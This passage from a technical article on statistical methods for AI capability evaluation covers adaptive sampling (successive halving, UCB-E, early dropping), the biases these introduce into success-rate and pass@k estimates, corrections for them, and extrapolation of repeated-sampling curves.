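UCB-E, which Audibert and his co-authors introduced alongside successive rejects, has no rounds. After every attempt, it calculates an optimistic score for each candidate and gives the next attempt to the candidate with the highest:

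observed success rate + √(*a*/*m*)

Here *m* is the number of attempts the candidate has had so far, and *a* is a number the evaluator chooses. With *a* = 1, a prompt with 50% success after 100 attempts has an optimistic score of 0.60, and one with 30% success after ten attempts has 0.62. The evaluator tries the second prompt next because its success rate is less certain after only ten attempts. As *a* grows, UCB-E approaches equal sampling. If *a* is too small, the method can abandon the best candidate after early failures. The best value of *a* depends on the gaps between the candidates' success rates, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance.

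In *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024) adapted UCB-E to pair the chosen model or prompt with a random question it hadn't yet answered. They tested this method and a variant, UCB-E-LRF, which predicts missing scores from patterns in the observed ones. They used six tables of scores, each covering 103 to 205 models or prompts and 784 to 1,546 questions, and repeated each test 50 times. They report that both methods found a top performer with 5 to 15% of the resources needed to run everything. For 153 models on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions, both methods succeeded every time with 8% of the possible model–question pairs, while methods that chose pairs at random needed 80 to 90%.

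"Top performer" is a slightly looser standard than "best". Zhou and colleagues counted a choice as correct if its score was within a set margin of the best, either 0.1 or 1 percentage point, or if a statistical test couldn't distinguish the two. The savings also depended on the gaps between scores. Prompts for the same model tend to perform alike, and on the hardest of these problems the search needed more than 20% of all pairs before it succeeded every time. Evaluators should therefore expect to save less when tuning prompts than when comparing models. The researchers set *a* = 1 because it worked best across their six tables, but an evaluator can't check this on a new benchmark before spending the budget.

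Predicted scores can save more, but they can also favour the wrong model. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, address this with a method called PULSE. Like UCB-E-LRF, PULSE uses patterns in other models' results to predict how a model would do on questions it hasn't answered. Each time the model answers a new randomly chosen question, PULSE compares the prediction with the actual result and uses the difference to correct the predictions for all unanswered questions. If the predictions are ten points too high on average, the corrections lower them by ten points on average, so the estimate stays unbiased. PULSE gives the predictions less weight when they prove uninformative.

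The team tested PULSE on stored results for 4,400 models. They used the older half of the models to learn which questions resemble each other and searched for the best model in the newer half. They ran 500 repetitions with a budget of 540,800 calls, about 2% of the calls needed to run 2,200 models on the 12,000 questions of the larger benchmark. They counted a run as correct only if it named the single best model. PULSE needed up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E to reach 95% accuracy. A version that used the predictions without correcting them did worse than both, and worse than using no predictions.

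PULSE's advantage may be smaller in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the experiment relied on thousands of older models' answers to the same questions, and a new or confidential benchmark has no such record. All three teams also ranked candidates by average performance on a single answer, and none tested whether their methods find the candidate with the best pass@k.

### When the best prompt depends on the number of attempts

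Suppose we compare two prompts on a benchmark of ten tasks. With prompt A, the model uses one standard approach, which succeeds on 60% of attempts at five of the tasks and never on the other five. With prompt B, the model varies its approach and succeeds on 10% of attempts at every task.

| *k* | Prompt A, pass@k | Prompt B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 47% | 27% |
| 6 | 50% | 47% |
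| 7 | 50% | 52% |
| 10 | 50% | 65% |
| 30 | 50% | 96% |

Prompt A's success rate on a single attempt is three times B's, but B overtakes it at seven attempts and has almost twice its pass@k at thirty. Successive halving that ranks prompts by single-attempt success will nearly always drop B. A ranks ahead about 90% of the time after one attempt at each task, if a coin toss settles ties, and about 99% of the time after three. A larger budget makes the mistake more likely because it measures single-attempt success more precisely, and A is better on that measure.

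The numbers are extreme, but Chen and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between pass@1 and pass@100 in the temperature settings they tested. An evaluator who used halving to choose a temperature by single-attempt success, and then reported pass@100 at that setting, would understate what the model can do. The final measurement could be unbiased for the chosen setting and still miss the capability, because the error came from choosing the temperature during elicitation.

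With enough attempts per task, the evaluator can fix this by ranking prompts by the number of tasks each has solved at least once. With three attempts per task, that count estimates pass@3, and A still ranks higher. With ten, B solves 6.5 tasks on average and A solves five, so B usually ranks higher. But the first round then takes 100 attempts per prompt instead of ten. The evaluator also doesn't know in advance how many attempts per task are needed to reach the point where the curves cross.

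Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that halving works for any score that settles to a final value as a candidate gets more attempts, and they point out that the score can be the best result so far instead of the average. Their guarantee requires a budget large enough for the scores to settle, which is demanding when successes are rare. On a task with *p* = 0.01, the first success takes about 100 attempts on average, so after a first round of ten attempts the task usually looks the same as an impossible one. If attempts are graded only as successes or failures, the best result on every solvable task is eventually a success, so those tasks all tie. The best result is more useful if the grader gives partial credit, for example for the number of steps completed in a simulated cyberattack.

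If the evaluator doesn't have enough attempts to rank prompts by pass@k, a precaution that uses little of the budget is to keep any prompt that has solved a task the leaders haven't. The evaluator would then keep prompt B after its first success on any of the five tasks that are impossible for A.

### Running halving on the eight tasks

Halving is much harder to justify when the candidates are tasks. It is designed to find the task with the highest success rate, which is the easiest one, and it gives that task the most attempts. On the invented benchmark with *p* from 0.8 down to 0, the evaluator would become increasingly certain that the model is best at the task with *p* = 0.8, which they don't need to know for a capability evaluation.

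Suppose first that each round ranks the tasks in their true order. The tasks with *p* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.5 then get 70 attempts each, or 140 of the 240. Those with *p* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.1 get 30 each, as they would under equal sampling, and the four hardest get ten each.

| *p* | Attempts under halving | Chance of at least one success | Chance under equal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
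| 0.5 | 70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected number solved** | | **4.64** | **5.46** |

The model would solve about 4.64 tasks at least once on average, compared with 5.46 under equal sampling. The additional 80 attempts at the two easiest tasks add practically nothing, and the entire loss comes from the three hardest tasks that the model can solve. Successive rejects lowers the average less because it drops tasks more gradually. Under the same assumption about the order, the model would solve about 5.05 tasks.

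Ranking tasks by their actual results adds noise, which lowers the expected number of solved tasks further, to about 4.37. The task with *p* = 0.1 fails all ten first-round attempts 35% of the time. It then survives only if fewer than four of the eight tasks have had a success, which happens in about one evaluation in six, and it wins the tie-break against the other tasks with no successes.

The first round, with ten attempts at each task, solves 4.30 tasks on average. The remaining 160 attempts, two thirds of the budget, add only 0.07 of a task, compared with 1.16 under equal sampling. Tasks usually survive the first round by having at least one success, and one success is enough to count as solved, so halving uses almost all of the later attempts on tasks whose status can no longer change.

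Refinements that help halving pick a winner can make this problem worse. Lalitha and colleagues improve the method by giving more attempts to candidates whose results vary more, since their averages are harder to estimate. In their example, a film that divides its audience needs more ratings than one that everybody likes. When each attempt at a task either succeeds or fails, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is close to zero when success is rare. If the evaluator knew the variances and followed this rule in the first round, the task with *p* = 0.5 would get about 25 of the 80 attempts and the task with *p* = 0.01 would get one.

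## Whether dropping tasks early underestimates rare successes

Successive halving left the four hardest of the eight tasks with ten attempts each, although the model can solve three of them. Any rule that gives up on tasks after early failures runs a similar risk, which Pilditch considers most serious when an evaluation is meant to detect a capability. The argument that such a rule underestimates the model has four premises:

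1. When successes are rare, the first few attempts usually all fail. With *p* = 0.02, ten attempts all fail 82% of the time.
2. The evaluator drops the task because of those failures.
3. After that, no further attempt can reveal a success.
4. The evaluator presents the recorded results as the model's performance on the task.

If all four are true, the reported performance is too low on average, but they aren't always true. On a benchmark where every solvable task has a *p* of at least 0.3, a solvable task fails ten times in a row less than 3% of the time, so dropping tasks barely lowers the estimate. Dropping tasks at random, regardless of their results, loses information but introduces no bias. The evaluator can also go back to some of the dropped tasks, or report "no success in ten attempts", which is accurate. The upper limit of 0.26 on *p* after ten failures also stays valid, because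 every task gets its first ten attempts.

### Fewer chances to succeed and a biased average

Dropping tasks after failures gives the model fewer chances to succeed, and it also makes the observed success rate a biased estimate of *p*. These two effects are easy to confuse.

Suppose *p* is 0.02 and the evaluator makes ten attempts, then decides at random whether to make twenty more, with an 18% chance of continuing. The chance of seeing at least one success is 23%, compared with 45% if the evaluator always makes thirty attempts. But the observed success rate still averages 0.02, because the decision to continue did not depend on the results.

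Now suppose the evaluator continues only if at least one of the first ten attempts succeeded. This also happens 18% of the time, so the average number of attempts is the same, at 13.7. The chance of seeing a success falls further, to 18%, and the observed rate averages only 0.009. Both rules produce the same number of successes on average, because they use the same average number of attempts. But this rule is less likely to produce at least one success on a task, since the additional attempts go only to tasks that the model has already solved.

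### The bias from dropping a task after *m* failures

The general rule is to make *m* attempts at a task, drop it if they all fail, and otherwise continue to *n* attempts. If the evaluator never dropped anything, the observed rate would average *p*. Dropping changes the record only when the first *m* attempts all fail, which has probability (1 − *p*)^m. In those cases, the other *n* − *m* attempts would have produced *p*(*n* − *m*) successes on average, which would have added *p*(*n* − *m*)/*n* to the observed rate. The evaluator records 0 instead. Subtracting the loss gives

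average observed rate = *p* [1 − (1 − *p*)^m (*n* − *m*)/*n*]

With *p* = 0.02, *m* = 10 and *n* = 30, this is 0.02 × (1 − 0.817 × 20/30), or 0.0091. The chance of seeing any success falls from 0.455 to 0.183. The same rule does less harm on easier tasks:

| *p* | Average attempts | Average observed rate | Observed rate as a share of *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 29.4 | 0.294 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 23.0 | 0.077 | 77% |
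| 0.05 | 18.0 | 0.030 | 60% |
| 0.02 | 13.7 | 0.0091 | 46% |
| 0.01 | 11.9 | 0.0040 | 40% |

As *p* approaches zero, the share in the last column approaches *m*/*n*, which is one third here.

Raising *n* without raising *m* makes the bias worse. If tasks that survive the first ten attempts get 100 attempts in total, the average observed rate for *p* = 0.02 falls to 0.0053, and with no limit on *n* it approaches 0.0037. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) give a similar example in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*. An experimenter draws one value from a distribution and, if it is extreme, switches permanently to a second distribution. The first distribution's sample average then stays at that value however long the experiment runs.

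The average of 0.0091 combines two groups of records. Tasks the evaluator drops have a recorded rate of 0, while tasks the evaluator keeps have an average observed rate of 0.050, two and a half times the true *p*. A reader who looks only at tasks with at least one success would therefore overestimate how reliably the model solves them.

On the eight tasks, the rule uses an average of 166 attempts instead of 240. The average observed rate falls only from 22.3% to 21.4%, because the three easiest tasks account for most of that rate. But the share of tasks solved at least once falls from 68% to 54%. A task now counts as solved only if one of its first ten attempts succeeds, so 54% is the benchmark's pass@10, even if the evaluator planned thirty attempts and calls it pass@30. An evaluator interested in average performance might accept this rule, but on a dangerous-capability benchmark where every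 task had a *p* of 0.02, the average success rate would appear to be 0.9% instead of 2%.

Dividing all successes by all attempts would correct the bias if every task had the same *p*, but it overcorrects when tasks differ in difficulty, because the easy tasks get more attempts and therefore more weight. On the eight tasks, it gives about 31%, well above the true 22%.

### Stopping at the first success

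An evaluator can also save attempts by moving on as soon as the model succeeds. The observed rate is then one divided by the number of attempts used. The first success comes on attempt *j* with probability (1 − *p*)^(*j* − 1) *p*, and the record then shows a rate of 1/*j*. Adding up these products over all *j* gives

average observed rate = *p* ln(1/*p*) / (1 − *p*)

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, use this case to show how stopping in response to results can bias an average upward. With *p* = 0.02, the average recorded rate is 0.080, four times the true rate. Limiting the attempts to thirty, and recording a rate of 0 if none succeeds, lowers the average only to 0.071. The estimate is too high because the record ends on a success, and further attempts would usually have lowered the rate.

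The same records still give an unbiased estimate of pass@k for any *k* up to a limit chosen in advance. The model succeeds within ten attempts if its first success comes by the tenth, and an evaluator who stops at the first success knows when it came. With a limit of thirty attempts per task, the model solves an average of 5.46 of the eight tasks, the same as when every task gets all thirty attempts. Stopping at the first success takes about 111 attempts instead of 240.

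Stopping at the first success makes the estimate of pass@1 much less precise. The evaluator can still estimate it without bias from whether the first attempt at each task succeeded, but the standard deviation of this estimate for the eight tasks is 11 percentage points, compared with two when each task gets thirty attempts. Stopping at the first success therefore works much better for finding out what the model can do at all than for finding out how often it succeeds.

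### When good results lead to more attempts

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It*, prove that a downward bias is common when an experimenter favours options that have done well so far. The options can be medical treatments, versions of a website, or, for an evaluator, tasks or configurations. In each round the experimenter picks one option to sample, using the results of earlier rounds. The theorem has two conditions:

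- **Exploit.** If the experimenter would pick an option with a given average, they would also pick it with a higher average from the same number of samples, as long as nothing else changed.
- **Independence of irrelevant options.** If the experimenter doesn't pick a particular option, its results have no influence on which of the others they pick.

Under these conditions, every option's observed average after a fixed number of rounds is, in expectation, at or below its true value. The expected average is below the true value whenever the number of times the experimenter samples the option depends on the option's results.

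The bias arises because an option with an unlucky start gets few or no further samples, so its average stays too low. Lucky starts don't fully offset this, because those options get more samples, which pull their averages back towards the true value.

The paper's smallest example shows both halves of this process in three rounds. Suppose prompt A succeeds on 60% of attempts and prompt B on 50%. The evaluator tries each prompt once, then uses the third attempt on whichever did better, or on A if they tie.

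Prompt B gets the third attempt only if A failed and B succeeded, which happens 20% of the time. B's perfect record then falls to an average of 0.75, a loss of 0.25. Over all evaluations, this lowers B's average by 0.05, from 0.50 to 0.45. In those same cases, A is left with a single failure. Another attempt would have raised its observed rate from 0 to 0.30 on average, so A loses 0.06 overall and averages 0.54 instead of 0.60. If *a* and *b* are the two success rates, the biases are

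bias of A = −½ *a*(1 − *a*)*b*

bias of B = −½ *b*(1 − *b*)(1 − *a*)

Prompt A is better and also has the larger bias, so an evaluator can't assume that the leading candidate's average is close to unbiased just because it gets more attempts. In their simulations, Nie and colleagues generally found the largest biases after few rounds, and an evaluator is likely to run only a few rounds when attempts are expensive.

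### Why the bias can also point upward

The theorem applies to an option fixed in advance and a number of rounds fixed in advance. Shin and colleagues consider the paper's title misleading for practitioners, who often stop when the results look good and then report the option that did best. They distinguish three decisions that can depend on results:

| Decision that favours good results | Direction of the bias |
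|---|---|
| Which option to sample next | Down |
| When to stop the experiment | Up |
| Which option to report | Up |

Each row assumes that the other two decisions ignore the results. If more than one decision depends on the results, the biases can partly cancel, and the overall bias can be upward or downward. For lil'UCB, a best-arm method, the researchers prove that the observed average of the option it reports is always too high, even though the method also favours good results when choosing what to sample.

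For an option that the experimenter fixes in advance, they also derive a formula for the size of the bias. If *N* is the number of times the option is sampled, then

bias = −Cov(observed average, *N*) / average *N*

The covariance is positive if high averages tend to come with many samples, and negative if they tend to come with few. When the evaluator drops a task with *p* = 0.02 after ten failures, the covariance is about 0.149 and the average number of attempts is 13.7. Dividing the covariance by the average number of attempts and reversing the sign gives a bias of −0.011, which matches the fall from 0.02 to 0.0091. If the evaluator instead stops at the first success, observed success rates are high when there are few attempts, so the covariance is negative and the bias is upward. The evaluator can predict the direction of the bias under a new rule by asking whether a better result would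 have led to more attempts at that task, which biases the estimate downward, or fewer, which biases it upward.

### Whether successive halving meets the conditions

Successive halving doesn't meet the independence condition. Suppose an evaluator tests four prompts and keeps the best two for the next round. Two of the other three prompts stay in if prompt A scores badly, but only one does if A scores well. A's results can therefore determine whether prompt B gets any more attempts, even when the evaluator isn't about to sample A.

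The original version of halving can also violate the Exploit condition. It ranks candidates on the current round alone, so it can drop a prompt with an excellent first round and a poor second one while keeping a prompt with a lower overall average. The theorem of Nie and colleagues therefore doesn't cover halving.

Its conclusion still holds, and *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) proves it directly for the original version. Turning one of a candidate's failures into a success, with everything else unchanged, can never make that candidate drop out sooner, so its number of attempts stays the same or rises. That is enough to make its average too low in expectation. The same reasoning works for the version that accumulates results across rounds.

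The researchers also show that the direction of the bias depends on how the run ended. A candidate's average is, in expectation, too low in the runs where it loses and too high in the runs where it wins. Both can be true of a candidate whose average over all runs is too low.

The paper describes a company that tests several versions of an online service and approves a version once its average revenue rises above a boundary. Over all outcomes, the averages from this test are too high, but those of the rejected versions are too low, so the company would be wrong to conclude that these versions are even worse than they look. Similarly, if halving drops a prompt at 20%, its true success rate is probably somewhat higher. The same applies to a task that is dropped early, and underestimating the success rate is the more worrying error when the task tests for a dangerous capability.

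### Scoring only the attempts that every task received

The simplest fix is to use only the first *m* attempts at each task. Every task received these attempts regardless of its results, so the success rate over them is an unbiased estimate of *p*, and the subset formula gives unbiased estimates of pass@k for *k* up to *m*. The evaluator can do this with existing data, as long as the log records the order of the attempts.

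Including the later attempts without a correction makes the estimate worse, even though it uses more data. On a task with *p* = 0.02, the true pass@10 is 0.18. Applying the subset formula to the first ten attempts gives 0.18 on average. If the formula is applied to all thirty attempts at surviving tasks and to the ten failures at dropped tasks, the average falls to 0.08.

Ignoring the later attempts raises the standard deviation of the pass@1 estimate on the eight tasks from 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points. It also makes an unbiased estimate of pass@30 impossible, because only the first ten attempts remain.

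There is a way to use the later attempts after all. A task that would have one success in thirty attempts survives only if that success falls among the first ten. If *p* is constant, every position is equally likely, so this happens one time in three. For each surviving task with one success, the evaluator has on average dropped two others that would also have had one. Counting the survivor three times makes up for them. For a task with *c* successes in thirty attempts, the probability of surviving is

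1 − C(30 − *c*, 10) / C(30, 10)

and the evaluator divides the task's result by this number. The results are unbiased estimates of pass@k for *k* up to 30, with no additional attempts. However, the method depends on success being equally likely on every attempt. The results for Qwen3.8-Max, which seemed to succeed more often on its first attempt than on later ones, show that an evaluator should check this. It also doesn't carry over easily to halving, where a task's chance of surviving depends on the results of all the others.

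### Continuing a random share of the failing tasks

A more robust repair must be set up before the evaluation starts. When a task fails its first *m* attempts, the evaluator continues to *n* attempts with probability *q*, and multiplies the results of the continued tasks by 1/*q* so that they also represent the dropped tasks. With *q* = 0.25, each continued task counts four times.

To see that this removes the bias, let *Y* be the estimate that the evaluator would have calculated from all *n* attempts at a failing task. It could be the observed success rate or an estimate of pass@k. The evaluator records *Y*/*q* with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, so the average record is

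*q* × *Y*/*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *Y*

Tasks with an early success contribute their *Y* unchanged, so the average over many repetitions is the same as if every task had received *n* attempts. The proof holds for any sequence of successes and failures, so *p* doesn't have to be constant. It requires only that the random draw is independent of how the later attempts would turn out, and that the evaluator divides the total by the original number of tasks, including those recorded as 0.

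For *p* = 0.02, *m* = 10, *n* = 30 and *q* = 0.25, 18% of such tasks continue because of an early success and another 20% because of the random draw. These tasks use an average of 10 + 20 × 0.387, or about 17.7, attempts instead of 30.

The weights add a lot of noise. If a continued task produces its first success after attempt ten, its pass@30 estimate is 4, which makes no sense for a single task and is useful only as part of an average. The table shows the results for the eight tasks, with standard deviations in percentage points in brackets.

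| Method | Average attempts | pass@1 | pass@30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty attempts at every task | 240 | 22.3% (2.0) | 68% (10) |
| Drop after ten failures, no correction | 166 | 21.4% (2.2) | 54% (11) |
| Score only the first ten attempts | 166 | 22.3% (3.5) | No unbiased estimate |
| Weight the surviving tasks | 166 | 22.3% (2.3) | 68% (23) |
| Continue a quarter of the failing tasks | 185 | 22.3% (2.6) | 68% (25) |

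Continuing a quarter of the failing tasks works well for pass@1. For pass@30, it saves 55 attempts but makes the standard deviation two and a half times as large, which isn't worthwhile with only eight tasks. Raising *q* to one half would reduce the standard deviation to 17 points and use about 203 attempts in total. With 800 tasks in the same mix of difficulties, the standard deviation would be a tenth as large, or about 2.5 points at *q* = 0.25, and the saving would be easier to justify.

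Very small values of *q* are risky because a handful of tasks can determine the score. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that adaptive estimates become unstable when a few items receive very large weights. Nie and colleagues tested weighting each result by one over its selection probability. Their selection rule picked the leading option 90% of the time and a random one otherwise, so some selections had a probability of only 2% or 5% and weights of 50 or 20. The mean squared error, which includes both bias and noise, was 2.4 to 4 times that of the uncorrected averages.

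Even so, the continued tasks give direct evidence of the successes that dropping misses, which the other methods do not. If the evaluator continues 50 failing tasks and none succeeds in 20 more attempts, early dropping probably missed few successes. If 10 of the 50 do succeed, the uncorrected score is clearly too low.

### Rescoring the winner on fresh attempts

When an evaluator searches for the best configuration, the winner's score usually needs the most correction. Suppose eight prompts all have a true success rate of 50% and each gets thirty attempts. The highest of the eight observed rates averages about 63%. The evaluator has measured every prompt without bias, but picking the highest result also picks the luckiest one, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

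The effect appears smaller in real prompt searches. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. They used two search methods and four budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens, then scored each shortlist of prompts on a separate set of questions. Each shortlist's highest score on those questions was on average 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method.

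Part of that gap is probably a real difference between prompts. The reference value is for someone who picks a prompt at random from the shortlist, with slightly higher odds for prompts that score better. A prompt that scores 40% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 30%, so the reference value is close to the shortlist's average. The best prompt should beat that average even without luck. The researchers also note that the gap can include differences between reporting rules.

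In another method, they chose the best prompt on one part of the questions, scored it on the rest, and averaged over repeated random splits. The ordinary method gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher. This difference is a better estimate of the inflation from luck, although choosing with fewer questions may also have led to slightly worse prompts. In controlled simulations, the inflation grew with the number of candidates, so a longer search makes the winning score less trustworthy.

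The evaluator can correct this bias by running the winning configuration again and reporting only the new results. The new attempts are independent of the luck that led to its selection, so their average is an unbiased estimate of its success rate. For the eight equal prompts, the new score would average 50%. The evaluator has to reserve part of the budget for these attempts. Reserving 40 of the 240 attempts leaves 200 for the search, and the new score for a prompt with a 60% success rate would have a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points.

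Fresh attempts at the same tasks correct for lucky attempts, but a prompt may also have won because it happens to suit those tasks. Measuring how the prompt performs on similar tasks in general requires fresh attempts on new tasks. Rescoring only the winner also leaves the rejected candidates' scores too low.

Nie and colleagues tested a version that covers every candidate. Each time the experimenter samples a candidate, they take two samples, one to guide later choices and one to estimate the average. The averages from the second set are unbiased for every candidate, but they leave out half of the data. In tests with 8 to 40 samples, their mean squared error was 1 to 35% higher than that of the uncorrected averages. An evaluator who needs trustworthy scores for all candidates may be better off sampling them equally from the start.

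### Conditional maximum likelihood

Nie and colleagues propose a more elaborate correction, conditional maximum likelihood, which uses all the data. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the value of *p* that makes the observed results most probable, and the conditional version does the same but takes the experimenter's choices during sampling as given. It therefore needs a precise description of the allocation rule.

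The researchers tested the correction on two or five normal distributions with 8 to 40 samples in total. It left between 2% and 18% of the original bias, and its mean squared error was 40% to 99% of the uncorrected averages' error. In these tests, the correction was more accurate than holding back half of the samples or weighting by one over the selection probability.

Those tests used continuous measurements, and rare successes under a strict dropping rule are a much less favourable case for the method. For example, an evaluator might drop a task after ten failures. Ten failures are normally evidence for a low *p*, because their probability, (1 − *p*)^10, is higher when *p* is lower. But if we condition on the task having been dropped, the ten failures are certain whatever the value of *p*. The conditional likelihood is then 1 for every *p*, so the method cannot single out an estimate. An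 ordinary likelihood, including one used in a Bayesian analysis, would still count the failures as evidence.

Surviving tasks cause trouble too. For a task with one success in thirty attempts, the conditional likelihood is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)^29 / [1 − (1 − *p*)^10]

This keeps rising as *p* falls towards zero, so the estimate is effectively 0 even though the model has solved the task. A surviving task must have at least one success, so the method doesn't count a single success as evidence of a higher *p*.

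Nie and colleagues avoid such problems by adding random noise to the scores that guide the experimenter's choices. An option with a poor record is then sometimes sampled again, much as a failing task sometimes continues when the evaluator draws a random number. The noise has to be part of the allocation rule before the first attempt, so it can't correct an evaluation that has already dropped tasks by a strict rule. In that case, the evaluator can still score the first ten attempts at each task from the log.

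## Giving hard tasks more attempts and predicting what was not sampled

Successive halving and early dropping both move attempts towards tasks the model has already solved. An evaluator can instead stop sampling a task once the model has solved it and give the remaining attempts to tasks where it has only failed. Whether that is a good use of the next attempt depends on the aim. If the aim is to have the model solve as many tasks as possible, the next attempt should go to the task where a first success is most likely. If the aim is to measure pass@k for a *k* much larger than the number of attempts per task, the evaluator needs to know how many tasks are very hard, and finding out can take many failed attempts.

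### Solving as many tasks as possible

Suppose the evaluator plans all attempts in advance, and each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*. After *m* attempts, one more adds a solved task only if the first *m* fail and the extra one succeeds, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)^m. Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, assigns attempts one at a time to the task where this probability is highest, and proves that no other plan solves more tasks on average. The probability peaks at *p* = 1/(*m* + 1), which is 0.33 after two attempts and 0.03 after thirty, so very hard tasks may never get an extra attempt.

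An evaluator who knew *p* for each of the eight tasks would plan 4, 7, 12, 29, 46, 70 and 72 attempts at the seven solvable tasks, from easiest to hardest, and none at the impossible one. The model would then solve 6.1 tasks on average, compared with 5.46 under equal sampling.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate *p*. Nguyen's method makes two attempts at each question, then splits the rest of the budget equally among the questions with conflicting answers. Across five open-weight models and five reasoning benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of the most common answer by about 2.3 percentage points over equal sampling. But the method also stops sampling a question when the model gives the same wrong answer twice. That may be acceptable when nobody can check the answers, but capability evaluators can do better because they have a grader.

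Inserting the success rate observed by the grader directly into the formula is no improvement. If the first few attempts all fail, the observed rate and the expected gain are both 0, and the task never gets another attempt. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in training, where two-stage methods stop sampling the hard problems that most need further attempts. One of its remedies is to start from a prior estimate above zero, so that a run of failures lowers the estimate without making it zero.

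### Power laws in repeated sampling

Predicting pass@k beyond the number of attempts made became attractive once researchers saw how regularly it grows. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made 10,000 attempts at each problem in several mathematics and programming benchmarks. The share of CodeContests programming problems that the small model Gemma-2B solved at least once rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. Many of their curves roughly followed the formula

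pass@k ≈ exp(*a* *k*^b)

where *a* and *b* are negative constants fitted to the data. The fit was poor in some cases, most clearly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal mathematics problems.

This regularity is surprising, because on a single task the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially. With *p* = 0.5, it halves with every attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* explains the slower improvement by the mixture of difficulties. As *k* grows, the easier tasks get solved and the remaining failures come from harder and harder ones. If *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average share of unsolved tasks after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1), which is a power law for large *k*. The paper proves that the power law's exponent depends only on how densely tasks are packed near *p* = 0. It also explains why Llama 3 8B showed no power law when researchers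 repeatedly tried to break its safeguards. Every harmful prompt worked within the available attempts, so no extremely hard prompts were left.

In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) reaches a similar result by assuming that the tasks' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Fitting this model to Brown and colleagues' data gave exponents of around 0.35, which means that halving the share of unsolved tasks takes about seven times as many attempts. But he could also reproduce the curves by assuming that attempts at the same task are correlated, so a good fit to the pass@k curve doesn't prove that the assumed mixture of difficulties is correct. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives a power law for a simple linear model.

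### The method of Kazdan and colleagues

Kazdan and colleagues combine a rule that favours hard tasks with a prediction for values of *k* that the evaluator can't measure directly. The method has four steps:

1. Find the tasks with the fewest successes so far. Among these, pick the one with the fewest attempts, at random if there is a tie.
2. Make one attempt at that task, record the result, and return to step 1 until the budget runs out.
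3. Find the beta distribution of *p* across tasks that makes all the recorded results most probable.
4. Calculate the average pass@k under that distribution.

The beta distribution has two parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to *p*^(α − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(β − 1), so a small α means that many tasks are very hard. For a task with *b* attempts and *s* successes, the probability of the result is

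C(*b*, *s*) × B(α + *s*, β + *b* − *s*) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard function available in statistical software. Statisticians call this the beta-binomial distribution. Step 3 multiplies these probabilities over all tasks and searches for the α and β that give the highest product. The prediction in step 4 is then

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + *k*) / B(α, β)

Comparing two candidate distributions shows how a few attempts per task can be used to predict the result of a thousand. With α = β = 1, all values of *p* are equally likely, and 9% of tasks should fail all ten attempts. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, 54% should. If about half of the tasks in a benchmark fail all ten attempts, the second distribution fits much better. It predicts a pass@1,000 of 78%, while the first predicts 99.9%.

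### How accurate the predictions are

Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on stored results from earlier studies, including that of Brown and colleagues. The results covered mathematics problems, programming problems and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Each benchmark had 100 to 200 tasks and three to six models, with 10,000 recorded attempts per task. The researchers used the method to predict pass@k for *k* from 10 to 1,000 from a small part of these results, with all 10,000 attempts per task as the ground truth. The paper describes total budgets of 10 to 1,000 attempts, but its main comparison uses a total of 10,000, or about 78 for each of 128 tasks.

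The method came closest to the ground truth across models and benchmarks, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of its competitors'. The researchers compared it with two older approaches:

- **Log-log regression** estimates pass@k for small *k*, draws a straight line through the estimates on logarithmic axes, and extends it. Its predictions were often far off and sometimes exceeded 100%.
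- **The discretised fit** from *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* sorts tasks into bins by observed success rate and fits a distribution to the bins. It consistently underestimated pass@k at large *k*.

Regression can predict poorly when the budget is small, because the curve may not yet have reached its final shape. Suppose the share of unsolved tasks after *k* attempts is 0.9/*k* + 0.1/*k*^0.1. A straight line on log-log axes through the values at *k* = 1 and *k* = 10 predicts a pass@1,000 of 99.5%, but the true value is 94.9%. The prediction is too high because the first term dominates at the start, but the second accounts for nearly all the failures by *k* = 1,000.

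The impossible predictions, however, come from the version of regression that Kazdan and colleagues describe. It fits pass@k itself as a power of *k*, which has no upper limit. Brown and colleagues' formula cannot exceed 100% and would have been a more demanding comparison.

### The fit matters more than the allocation

The tests on real data changed both the fitting method and the allocation rule. The older approaches used equal sampling, while the new fit used the rule that favours hard tasks. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the benefit of the allocation rule on these datasets.

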